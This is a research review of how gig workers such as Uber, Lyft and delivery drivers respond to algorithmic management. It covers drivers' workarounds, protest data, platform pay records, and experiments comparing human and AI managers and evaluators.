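Drivers also find ways to exploit bonuses and pay guarantees. In a 2020 interview, a Berlin driver described an Uber offer that cut commission to 10% after 50 trips in a week. Drivers made short trips between tourist sights to reach 50 quickly, then looked for long airport fares. On days when Uber guaranteed about €20 an hour to those who accepted every request, the driver cut the phone's internet connection as a request came in, so that the system recorded a technical fault instead of a refusal. By 2015, American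 drivers were exploiting such guarantees by parking where requests were unlikely.

There is less evidence from Lagos, and it comes from Arubayi (2021), cited by Lata. Drivers there manipulated ride-hailing apps with bots and other unofficial software, and learned to create surges by following the example of Uber drivers in the United States. Tactics that exploit the app can spread between countries because many of them have much the same software. *Khep*, by contrast, depends on local conditions, including a commission high enough to be worth avoiding and passengers who are willing to bargain.

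### Does bending the rules serve the platform?

Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at the Wharton School, argues that many of these tactics help produce consent. In her article *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), she writes that ride-hailing apps constantly give drivers small choices from a narrow range of options. Some drivers use what she calls engagement tactics, such as following the app's suggestions, while others use deviance tactics, such as manipulating the data the app receives. Both groups come to feel skilled and in control, which aligns their efforts with the company's aims. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, she gives the example of drivers who decline several rides in a row to push up the surge price. The drivers gain a sense of choice, and the company benefits because they stay online.

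The argument has a precedent in the sociologist Michael Burawoy's study of factory work, which Vasudevan and Chan (2022) recount in *Gamification and work games*. Machine operators earned a bonus for producing more than a set amount, and they improvised tools and sped up their machines to do it. Burawoy himself felt the appeal of the game of beating the target, since winning brought prestige and pride as well as money. The operators bent the rules, but they also produced more for the company.

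Other researchers treat the same acts as opposition. McDaid describes switching the app on and off to confuse the algorithm as a way for drivers to reclaim autonomy, while Cameron lists it among the choices that keep drivers working. Lata classifies *khep* as "everyday resistance", a term from the political scientist James Scott, who studied peasants in Malaysia. The term covers quiet, disguised acts by people for whom open confrontation is too dangerous.

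Vasudevan and Chan see both consent and resistance in how drivers use the app that Uber introduced in 2018, which presented work as games with money and status as prizes. They examined the app and drivers' discussions of it. They call it "grinding" when drivers keep accepting trips as the design encourages, and count this as consent. They count "oppositional play", which means using the app's features in ways that Uber did not intend, for instance by lengthening trips on purpose, as resistance.

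These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different periods. A driver who creates a surge may take money from the company or its passengers that evening, and may also keep driving for another six months because the trick was satisfying. A platform's reaction suggests which effect matters more to it. If every workaround served the platforms, their managers would have little reason to close the gaps that Dasgupta et al. describe. Uber's apparent tolerance of the Berlin drivers who skip the return to base fits Cameron's argument better. *Khep* fits it poorly because the company loses its commission, although a driver may stay on Uber partly to meet new private customers.

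The claim that a sense of skill keeps drivers working is harder to test. Drivers who know many tricks may have stayed because they enjoy using them, or may have learned them by staying a long time. Others remain because they have few alternatives. For some, the satisfaction may last only as long as the extra income, as with the driver who quit after his surge tactic failed. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron calls for human involvement in decisions and a process for appealing against them, and she does not argue that drivers' contentment makes the system fair.

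### Are protests about pay or about the algorithm?

The best count of collective action comes from the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, a database built mainly from online news reports. Bessa and colleagues used it to identify 1,271 protests in ride-hailing, food delivery, courier services and grocery delivery across 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. Strikes and log-offs made up 38% of the protests, demonstrations 36% and legal action 16%. Informal groups of workers took part in about 80%, and in nearly half they acted without a union or other organisation.

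Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective*, analysed the same protests by cause and region. The table shows the percentage of protests with each selected cause, and a protest could have more than one.

| Cause | All regions | Europe | Asia | North America | Latin America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 63 | 62 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 67 |
| Employment status | 20 | 30 | 6 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
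| Health and safety | 19 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 47 | 34 |
| Deactivation | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Pay was the leading cause of protest everywhere, while the other causes varied with local conditions. Employment status mattered most where being an employee brings substantial legal protections, and workers in those places were also more likely to sue. Legal action accounted for 38% of protests in North America but only 2% in Asia. Umney and colleagues found that strikes and informal groups tended to go with demands about pay, hours and costs, while lawsuits and established unions went with demands about workers' rights and status. During the pandemic, the share of protests over health and safety rose from 11% before 2020 to 65% in the second quarter of that year.

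Bessa and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about treating algorithmic control as central to platform workers' discontent. The figures support this only in part, because the index had no category for algorithms, so a strike against pricing software that lowered fares would count as a protest about pay. Bessa and colleagues reply that even in studies of algorithms, workers are often chiefly worried about how the software affects their pay or their access to work. This is a fair answer about whether workers object to their terms, but it leaves open whether they would have minded the same pay cut less from a human manager.

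Some grievances are also more likely than others to lead to collective protest. A fare cut affects every driver in a city at once and gives them a shared reason to strike, while a deactivation affects one driver, who may be the only one angry about it. The small share of protests about deactivation therefore does not mean that drivers think it unimportant. News reports will also miss small or hidden actions, especially in countries that restrict the press.

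The index is compatible with *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, which set out to explain why Uber drivers in Australia protested together so little. The index recorded only 32 protests in Australia in three and a half years. Worldwide, protests usually lasted less than a day, and the most common size was between 11 and 49 people. Platform workers protest in many places, but on any one platform usually only a small minority take part. The database has since grown to nearly 2,000 protests, according to WageIndicator's *Leeds Index*.

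Protesters' detailed demands are more informative about the algorithm than these categories. The Dhaka association wanted Uber to cut its commission to 10%, reopen blocked accounts and compensate the affected drivers, open a 24-hour support centre, and fix problems in the app. Meeting these demands would change the terms of the work and add human help, but the software would still assign the trips.

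### What a workaround reveals about motive

A workaround is good evidence of a conflict of interest. A driver who disconnects from the internet wants to collect the hourly guarantee without making the trips Uber wants. Interviews can fail to reveal such conflicts because people may not admit to a trick or may not think of it as resistance. But the conflict would remain if a person ran the scheme. If a human dispatcher promised €20 an hour regardless of the number of trips, drivers would soon avoid radio calls. Drivers and customers would also arrange rides privately to avoid a human agent who took 25% of each fare.

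A tactic shows aversion to AI managers only if the worker gives something up to avoid them, for instance by taking lower pay to do the same job under a human dispatcher. Most of the tactics described here instead raise the worker's earnings or save unpaid effort while the app continues to assign the work. The Lagos drivers who used bots against the ride-hailing apps even added automation, so they were evidently willing to let software work for them.

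Behaviour can also conceal aversion. A driver who hates taking orders from software but has a car loan to repay may accept every trip, and the platform's records would look the same as for a driver who does not mind.

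## What platform records show about drivers' behaviour and pay

Platforms record every offer, trip and payment, so researchers can use their data to check some of what drivers say in interviews. A study of British Uber drivers largely supports drivers' claims about pay. Most of the drivers it followed earned less per hour after Uber changed its pricing in 2023, and Uber took a larger share of expensive fares. Records from Asia show that drivers often ignore an app's advice about where to go, and records from Los Angeles suggest that they drive more for a company that improves its terms. Like the interview studies, these datasets include no drivers working under a human dispatcher.

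### Ignoring the app's advice

Ride-hailing drivers spend almost half their working hours without a passenger, according to an estimate cited in *i-Rebalance* (2024), a proposal for tailoring location advice to each driver. Platforms try to reduce this idle time by suggesting where drivers should wait, but many drivers ignore the suggestions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using the rollout of a recommendation system on a large Asian platform. They combined surveys of drivers with records of individual tasks, and compared the recommendations with each driver's past experience of the same place at the same time.

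Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with that experience. They were also less likely to follow a recommendation when other drivers were doing something different. The researchers call this herding, and found it especially when drivers were uncertain. Herding was weaker among drivers who had more experience or had already done well by following the algorithm.

The algorithm makes all the recommendations in this comparison, but they vary in how well they fit the driver's experience or other drivers' movements. If drivers simply disliked advice from software, they would have no reason to treat these recommendations differently, so the pattern suggests that they were judging the advice itself. But a driver who never looked at the recommendations would still appear to follow any that pointed to their usual waiting place. Records from before a rollout can help identify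 these habits, since they show where drivers went without advice. Herding is harder to interpret, because drivers who all head for the station may be copying one another or may all know that a train is due.

Refusing can also be rational when the recommendation is correct. *Algorithm Aversion* points out that algorithms designed to benefit a whole system can conflict with their users' incentives. Suppose ten drivers are waiting in a city centre where eight passengers will request rides in the next half hour, so each driver has an 80% chance of a ride. A suburb with no drivers has a 70% chance of producing one request. If one driver moves to the suburb, the expected number of rides rises from 8 to 8.7. This benefits the platform, its passengers and the nine drivers who stay, whose chances rise to 89%. But the driver who moves has only a 70% chance of a ride, and has paid for the fuel to get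 there.

The platform could solve this by using its commission on the extra rides to pay the driver to move. Without that payment, a self-interested driver should refuse the advice, whether it came from the app or a human dispatcher. Following it would be even worse for the driver if the app sent all ten drivers to the suburb. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, by the editors of the journal issue that carried the study, notes that low uptake is a particular risk when a system serves the organisation more than the person using it.

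Surveys of drivers fit this explanation. *i-Rebalance* surveyed 99 drivers for Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and found that expected income and personal preferences both affected whether they said they would accept a recommendation to move. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) found that relatively inexperienced drivers and highly satisfied ones were more likely to go to the areas their app highlighted. The result on experience seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that experience increased use of the algorithm. The two findings may both hold if newcomers follow highlighted areas because they have no better information, while experienced drivers rely less on what their peers are doing and so have one less reason to reject a recommendation.

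Liu and colleagues studied advice, which drivers could ignore, so their results may not apply to binding decisions such as fares and deactivations. The system they studied is also at least four years old, because the journal stopped taking submissions for the issue in December 2022.

### What happened when Lyft improved its terms

In February 2024 Lyft made two changes at once. It guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other external charges, and made up any shortfall. It also began to show drivers what the passenger paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept. Before then, drivers saw passengers' payments only in a weekly summary. Both changes reached major urban markets first and the rest of the United States three months later.

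Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, treated the delay as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups they did not assign. Lyft supplied records of about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets, but did not pay for the research. Drivers joined the scheme the first time they dropped off a passenger in the Los Angeles market, and it then covered all their trips. The researchers measured how much drivers' behaviour changed after they joined, and subtracted the change over the same weeks among similar drivers who had not yet joined. The difference is the effect of the scheme if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

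The researchers also made three narrower comparisons. All four showed drivers working more hours for Lyft, but the estimates differ widely:

| Comparison | Drivers | Rise in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the scheme against similar drivers not yet in it | 55,219 | 33% |
| Drivers working just inside the Los Angeles boundary against drivers just outside it | 9,040 | 19% |
| Drivers in the scheme against themselves a year earlier | 5,055 | 22% |
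| The same, but only drivers who had worked solely in Los Angeles and joined in the first week | 1,335 | 9% |

The smallest estimate is probably the closest to the truth. Drivers could join the scheme only by completing a trip, so a Los Angeles driver who took the first few weeks off counted as not yet in it. The broadest comparison therefore exaggerates the effect, because it compares people who were working with a group that included people who were not. Passengers' behaviour also points to a smaller effect, since every trip needs a passenger and the number of times people opened the app rose by only about 3% in Los Angeles relative to the neighbouring markets.

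Even a 9% increase may not mean that drivers worked longer in total. Lyft's data did not show when drivers were waiting for a request, so the researchers counted hours only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A driver who spent the same evening in the car but waited less would appear to have worked more. Drivers may also have moved some of their hours from Uber to Lyft. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who used several apps responded more strongly, which is consistent with this explanation.

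Everyone in the scheme received the guarantee and the information together, so the study cannot cleanly separate their effects. The researchers tried to separate them by looking at 7,232 drivers who had received more than 70% of passengers' payments in every week before the change. Judging by their past record, the guarantee would not have raised these drivers' pay, but their hours still rose by 31%, compared with 42% for drivers who had fallen below 70% at least once. The researchers conclude that both changes had an effect, and suggest that transparency may have mattered more.

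That conclusion is shaky because drivers who had always earned more than 70% still gained protection against a bad week in the future, and Lyft told them about it. Other results in the study suggest that this protection mattered. Hours rose by about 38% among drivers whose hourly earnings had been steady, but the researchers detected no clear effect among those whose earnings had varied most. They infer that drivers with steady earnings dislike risk and valued the guarantee more, although they call their measure of risk tolerance "a little tenuous". All these figures come from the broadest comparison, which is biased towards people who were already working. To isolate the effect of transparency, Lyft would have had to give some drivers the information without the guarantee.

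Drivers changed which trips they took. The share that began in busy areas rose by 17% and the share at peak hours by 7%, while cancellations rose very slightly. The researchers think that seeing how each fare was divided helped drivers choose more profitable trips. If so, secrecy had been costing drivers money, and their complaints about it were partly about pay.

Lyft's revenue per hour from these drivers also rose, so the changes seem to have helped the company too. Software assigned the trips throughout, and drivers spent more time working once the terms improved, as one would expect if the earlier terms had been putting them off. Drivers may also have some aversion to the software, since people who dislike an AI manager may still work more when the pay is better.

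### Pay before and after Uber's dynamic pricing

British Uber drivers experienced the reverse of Lyft's change. Until 2023, the fare depended on the time and distance of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, originally 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. This system sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid.

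Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined the effects without needing Uber's cooperation. UK data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests for 258 drivers, who volunteered the results for the study. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers also helped the researchers decide what to measure.

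How much hourly pay fell depends heavily on whether waiting counts as work. An employment tribunal ruled that it does, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2021, but Uber pays only for the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger. With waiting included, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%. Counting only the time Uber pays for, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. These figures are adjusted for inflation but are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The two measures imply that paid time shrank from about 60% of drivers' available hours to 53%, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

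The average could have shifted only because different people were driving, so the researchers followed 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and differed little in their hours or experience. Those who earned more afterwards tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them, which might have reduced their waiting time.

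Uber's average share of each fare was still 25% after the change, but the median was 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of more expensive trips, which can raise its income without changing the average percentage. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of a driver's paid time, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They left out the year in between because Uber's records did not contain usable passenger fares for it.

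To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained statistical models to estimate the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models using R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

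The full results support a weaker conclusion. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so some old patterns had survived. A score as low as −54 may be partly due to the model or the data, and the meaning of at least one field in Uber's records changed in 2022. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips scored 0.89, so pay under the new system followed patterns a computer could learn from many drivers' pooled data. An individual driver sees far less data and may still find pay unpredictable.

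### Were the drivers right?

Drivers in the study's workshops suspected that Uber was taking more than the 25% it claimed. One had asked a passenger what she paid and learned that it was £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. When the BBC reported that Uber's share could reach 47%, the company replied that such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for many years. The average calculated by Binns and colleagues is consistent with Uber's reply, but the drivers were right that the company often took more than 25%, especially from the most expensive fares. Uber calculates its share differently, by deducting passengers' discounts and charges such as road tolls. In December 2024 it began to show drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each fare.

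The records also support drivers' reports that they were earning less and waiting longer. They do not establish that dynamic pricing was the cause, because the study had no comparison group of similar drivers who stayed on the old system. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Workshop participants blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits, which would have reduced pay under fixed prices too. The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. The volunteers were slightly younger than other drivers, with a similar mix of men and women, but people who seek help from a workers' organisation may have had more trouble than most.

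These results cover Britain after 2023, so they don't show whether American drivers were right about "Uber math" in 2015. They also don't show whether the app offers less work to people who turn down low-paid trips, as drivers in both countries suspect. Uber denies that it does, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, and also denies that it personalises or manipulates fares. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", with trips targeted according to drivers' preferences and behaviour. This implies that Uber personalises which trips it offers, but not that it punishes refusals. The better-paid British drivers had higher acceptance rates, but this doesn't show whether the app punishes refusals, because drivers who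 accept more trips will have more paid work even if the app treats everyone alike.

### Why drivers stay

One reason so many drivers keep driving, even if they have good reason to complain, may be that they value choosing their own hours. *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, used Uber drivers' hourly earnings to estimate how much this freedom was worth. The minimum pay for which a person will work varies from hour to hour. A parent might drive for $12 an hour on a quiet morning but want $50 to miss collecting a child from school. The researchers estimated these minimums from when drivers chose to work and what they could expect to earn. They then added up how far actual earnings exceeded the minimums, an excess economists call the worker's surplus. Drivers' surplus was more than twice what they would have received under less flexible arrangements.

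A surplus of this size can keep people in a job whose management they dislike. Suppose driving for Uber leaves someone $100 a week better off than their next-best option, before counting how they feel about the app. If they would give up $60 a week to escape the app's management, they are still $40 better off staying. Staying therefore shows only that the job as a whole is better than the alternatives, which may be very poor. Quitting is not clear evidence of dislike either, since many people take up driving as a stopgap and leave when they find something else.

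Flexibility also makes it harder to separate algorithmic management from the terms of the job. A human dispatcher could let a handful of drivers choose their own hours, but a company could hardly do this for millions of drivers without software. Some of what drivers like about the job may therefore depend on the same technology that sets their fares and closes their accounts.

The software that lets drivers choose their hours can also limit that choice. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan studied a ride-hailing algorithm that favoured drivers who worked long, continuous hours. They estimate that, without this preference, another 10% of drivers would switch to flexible schedules. Drivers' observed hours therefore partly reflect what the algorithm rewards, and not only how long drivers want to work.

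Binns and colleagues' records include drivers who stayed with Uber without being content. All 93 drivers whose hourly pay fell were still driving for the company a year after dynamic pricing began. They had in some sense accepted the new system, since they could not use the app without it. One workshop participant said drivers had agreed to it "because we do not have any other option".

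## Field experiments with gig workers

Interviews and platform records rarely include people who do the same gig work under a human manager, but a randomised experiment can create such a group. Results so far are mixed. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, workers reacted much the same way whether a person or an algorithm decided their bonus. In experiments with other online workers, some who expected an AI to judge them put in less time, and workers under an algorithm gave their peers less advice. Other experiments kept the algorithm and varied how much choice or explanation delivery riders had.

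### A person or an algorithm deciding a bonus

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, hired 504 Mechanical Turk workers to complete a 100-item personality test, which took about 15 minutes. Workers who took the test seriously would earn a $1.30 bonus. The researchers told 266 randomly chosen workers that an algorithm would decide whether they had been serious, and told the other 238 that a researcher would decide. They chose this kind of judgement because earlier studies suggested that people think it needs psychological insight and doubt that machines have any.

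Both managers applied the same three checks. They flagged workers whose answers hardly varied, who answered similar questions inconsistently, or who gave absurd replies to items such as "I can count from one to twenty-five". The pay and rules were identical and only the decision-maker differed, as needed to isolate aversion to AI managers.

The next day, 363 workers returned for the verdict. The researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong verdict, denying the bonus to serious workers and giving it to careless ones. Afterwards, they told everyone the truth and paid the serious workers who had wrongly lost the bonus.

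The researchers found no significant difference between the two managers on any of their main measures. The table shows three of the results, and the intervals in its last column are calculated from the published averages and group sizes.

| Measure | Algorithm | Human | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test seriously | 63.9% | 64.3% | −0.4 points (−8.8 to 8.0) |
| Own rating of seriousness, from 1 to 7 | 6.37 | 6.36 | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) |
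| Returned on the second day | 73.7% | 70.2% | 3.5 points (−4.4 to 11.4) |

The two groups also reported similar effort, enjoyment, nervousness and autonomy, and were about equally willing to do a similar task again. Serious workers who lost the bonus found the decision unfair to a similar degree whether the algorithm or the researcher had made it. They seem to have minded being wrongly judged and losing the money more than who made the decision.

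The experiment rules out a large effect on effort but not a modest one. The uncertainty in the first row of the table comes from the standard formula for a difference between two percentages:

√(0.639 × 0.361 / 266 + 0.643 × 0.357 / 238) ≈ 0.043

The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the algorithm could have made almost 9 more workers in every 100 careless, or 8 more serious, without the experiment detecting it. A company with 10,000 workers would notice if 800 of them became careless.

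The test of fairness is even less precise. About 220 of the workers who returned had been serious, and they were split among four combinations of manager and verdict, or roughly 55 in each if they divided evenly. With groups of that size, the estimate of how much worse, if at all, a wrong verdict felt from an algorithm has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread). Psychologists generally call an effect of that size medium.

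Dong and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the share of serious workers, the data were about 26 times as likely if the manager made no difference as they were under the alternative hypothesis. This ratio depends on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative. If those are large, the ratio can favor "no difference" even when a small effect exists.

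The human manager in this experiment was also barely present. Workers never spoke to the researcher, could not explain themselves and had nobody to appeal to. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the decision-maker's identity, but it leaves out the conversation and discretion that drivers say they miss. The algorithm was a short script with fixed rules, so the results may not apply to a language model that gives orders and replies to workers.

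### Experiments that found a difference

*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,153 participants. One was a field experiment, which TUM's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes. About 1,000 workers from an online labour platform wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one group, and a person did the same for the other. The two groups' slogans were of similar quality, in line with the Mechanical Turk result. But when the researchers asked the workers to advise other people on writing slogans, those managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse.

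A company would have missed this downside if it had looked only at the slogans. Drivers' forums show that gig workers do help one another under algorithmic management, although much of that help is with getting around the platform.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, found an effect on effort itself. In July and August 2025 they used Prolific to recruit 1,491 Americans who had agreed to volunteer a few minutes for a good cause. The volunteers wrote messages asking people to donate to a food bank. The researchers told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate their message, and others that an AI would. They also promised some volunteers performance pay of up to $1, plus $10 for each of the 20 best messages.

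Paid volunteers with an AI evaluator spent 23 seconds less on the message, a fall of about 7% that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference among unpaid volunteers was smaller and less certain. The researchers had planned in advance to compare volunteers by how much they cared about food shortages, and this gave a clearer result. Those who cared less spent 36 to 40 seconds less (12–14%) when an AI would judge them, whether or not they were paid. The researchers detected no effect among those who cared more.

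The volunteers mainly doubted whether the AI could recognise a good message. If it could not, some of their extra effort would be wasted, so they could reasonably cut back even if they did not dislike being evaluated by a machine. But when the researchers adjusted for how effective each volunteer thought the evaluator was, the fall in effort shrank by only about a quarter. They suggest that AI evaluation also discourages people in some other way. Alternatively, a single rating from 0 to 10 may measure people's doubts too crudely for the adjustment to account for them fully.

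Telling volunteers that the AI looked for sympathetic and relatable messages did not help either. They believed it used these criteria but did not think it was any better at applying them.

This result may be compatible with the Mechanical Turk result. Abel and colleagues had three times as many participants and measured effort in seconds, whereas the earlier experiment classified workers as serious or careless. A worker who spent 12% less time on a personality test could still pass all three checks. The tasks also differed, since judging an appeal for donations takes more taste than spotting careless answers.

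In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Prolific workers in November 2024 to caption 20 images each, with a $1 bonus for every caption ranked in the top 30% for its image. A graduate student judged 103 of the workers and ChatGPT judged the other 105. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against the other group's 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. They were also about twice as likely to paste in text (roughly 20% against 10%), a sign of outside help.

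Human and AI graders both rated captions written for ChatGPT lower than captions of the same length written for a person. This comparison calls for some caution because the judge also affected how long the captions were. A worker who would have written a good short caption for a person may have padded it for ChatGPT, and the analysis then compares it with captions that were long without padding.

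The pattern looks more like adaptation than aversion. Workers may have guessed that software rewards length and would not detect or penalize pasted text, much as drivers learn what a platform measures. They may guess differently now, because AI judges have improved a great deal since 2024. Companies have a strong financial reason to use AI judges regardless. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 plus a day's programming with ChatGPT, compared with $6,480 with graduate students.

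### Do case studies make workers look too content?

Dong and colleagues use their result to argue that the two most common methods err in opposite directions. They think scenario studies exaggerate hostility to AI managers, for three reasons. People underestimate how well they will adapt to change. Those who have never had an AI manager may rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. And participants asked how they would feel under an AI manager may answer the easier question of how they feel about switching to one now.

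Some evidence supports this. Dong and colleagues cite one study in which people expected job interviews with an AI to be less fair, and another in which people who had done simulated interviews found human and AI interviewers about equally fair. Their own survey of UK adults also found widespread disapproval of AI managers that did not appear on Mechanical Turk, although people can dislike the replacement of managers in general without minding how one small bonus is decided.

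The second half of the argument is that case studies of real workplaces exaggerate workers' acceptance of AI managers. Companies introduce AI management first where it works best, and workers who hate it can leave. Those who remain may hide their dissatisfaction if they fear for their jobs. Case studies also usually lack a comparison group of workers with human managers.

Research on gig work does not fit this well. The studies of Uber drivers in the United States, Australia and France all reported anger about pay, secrecy or suspensions, and newer accounts are similar. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, an interviewee says workers in India often complain that new recruits get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. In Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*, Alexi Edwards, a delivery worker and union delegate in Australia, describes DoorDash's support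 software as a "hostile AI gatekeeper" that made it hard for him to reach a human.

The favourable case studies that Dong and colleagues list are not typical of gig work. One is Kusk and Bossen's study of Wolt, which managed its couriers unusually leniently. Others found that workers produced more under AI management, but close monitoring may raise output even when workers resent it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that favourable reactions appear mainly where the AI decides fairly, takes account of workers' experience or has human oversight.

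The biases they describe exist, but researchers who recruit through unions or search drivers' forums for complaints are likely to find more hostility than usual. A case study can therefore overstate either acceptance or hostility, depending on how its researchers found people.

The findings from the interviews and the Mechanical Turk experiment may also be compatible, since workers may be angry about their terms but care little whether a person or a machine imposes them. Edwards said the software's behaviour "isn't the AI's fault" and blamed how it was programmed and trained.

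### Choosing orders and taking advice

Experiments that keep an algorithm in charge but change what it does test the terms of the work. For *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* (2023), Chan, Kyung and colleagues worked with one of the largest delivery riders' unions in Asia. They recruited riders who all delivered for the food app with the largest market share, about 60%, and randomly assigned them to three arrangements. In the first, an algorithm assigned each order and the rider had no choice. In the second, the rider chose from a list of orders that an AI had recommended. In the third, the rider made decisions without an algorithm.

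Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those whose orders the algorithm assigned, but made more profit per kilometre. They also felt more skilled and more autonomous than riders in the other two groups, including the one with no algorithm, which suggests that riders did not simply dislike having software involved. Perhaps a short list of good options saved them from searching through poor ones while leaving the decision to them.

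Both accounts give the direction of these effects but not their sizes, and profit per kilometre can rise while hourly earnings fall. Suppose a rider makes $4 on a four-kilometre delivery that takes 20 minutes, or $1 a kilometre and $12 an hour. If choosing from a list raises the profit to $4.40 but the delivery takes 24 minutes, the rider makes 10% more per kilometre but $11 an hour. Kyung concludes that choice improved riders' finances, but a rider paid by the delivery would want to know the effect on hourly earnings. Customers and restaurants might also object to the slower service.

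None of the three groups had a human dispatcher, so the experiment cannot show whether riders would prefer one. It does suggest that a platform could reduce some of the resentment by giving riders a real choice of orders.

Gig workers also follow software when it makes their work easier. In a large randomised experiment on Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* tested a tool that guided shoppers to products inside a store. It made them 3.29% more efficient and improved the quality of their work by 3.83%. It was especially useful on complex orders. Shoppers also became 32.5% more likely to work in more than one store, presumably because they no longer needed to know each layout. The platform could not easily force anyone to use the tool, so these gains suggest that many shoppers chose to, though the tool did not control their pay or accounts.

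Workers may turn down an AI's advice because a human manager is evaluating them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork in July 2025 to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They earned $10 for half an hour's work, and 30% of them would get a second job at twice the rate, partly on the advice of a human-resources specialist. Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate they were, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

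Freelancers whose use of AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the private group, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Both groups had the same AI, so distrust of it cannot explain the difference. Almog found that freelancers worried about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. The worry had some basis, because when he rehired some of them to rate one another, they penalised a colleague slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong, although their own pay depended only on the colleague's later accuracy.

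### Explaining a decision to a rider

Secrecy is one of gig workers' main complaints, and platforms could answer it by explaining their decisions. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, tested different kinds of explanation with 1,107 gig workers, whom Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss* identifies as workers for a major Chinese food-delivery platform. Explanations could be global, describing how the system works in general, or local, describing why it reached a particular decision. They could also be factual, giving the causes of an outcome, or counterfactual, describing what would have changed it. For a rider whose rating has fallen after a late delivery, the four combinations might read as follows:

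| | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Late deliveries lower riders' ratings. | Riders who deliver on time keep higher ratings. |
| **Local** | Your rating fell because this order was 12 minutes late. | Your rating would not have fallen if this order had arrived 12 minutes earlier. |

Workers accepted decisions more readily with local explanations than with global ones, and with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones. The researchers think local explanations seemed more relevant and counterfactual ones told workers how to do better next time. Workers who accepted a decision also viewed their relations with management more favourably.

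Combining the two weakened these benefits. The researchers attribute this to cognitive load, the demand a message makes on a reader's limited working memory. Lu says in Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) that a worker then has to analyse the reason for a penalty while imagining how they could have avoided it. That could be too much for a rider reading a phone in traffic.

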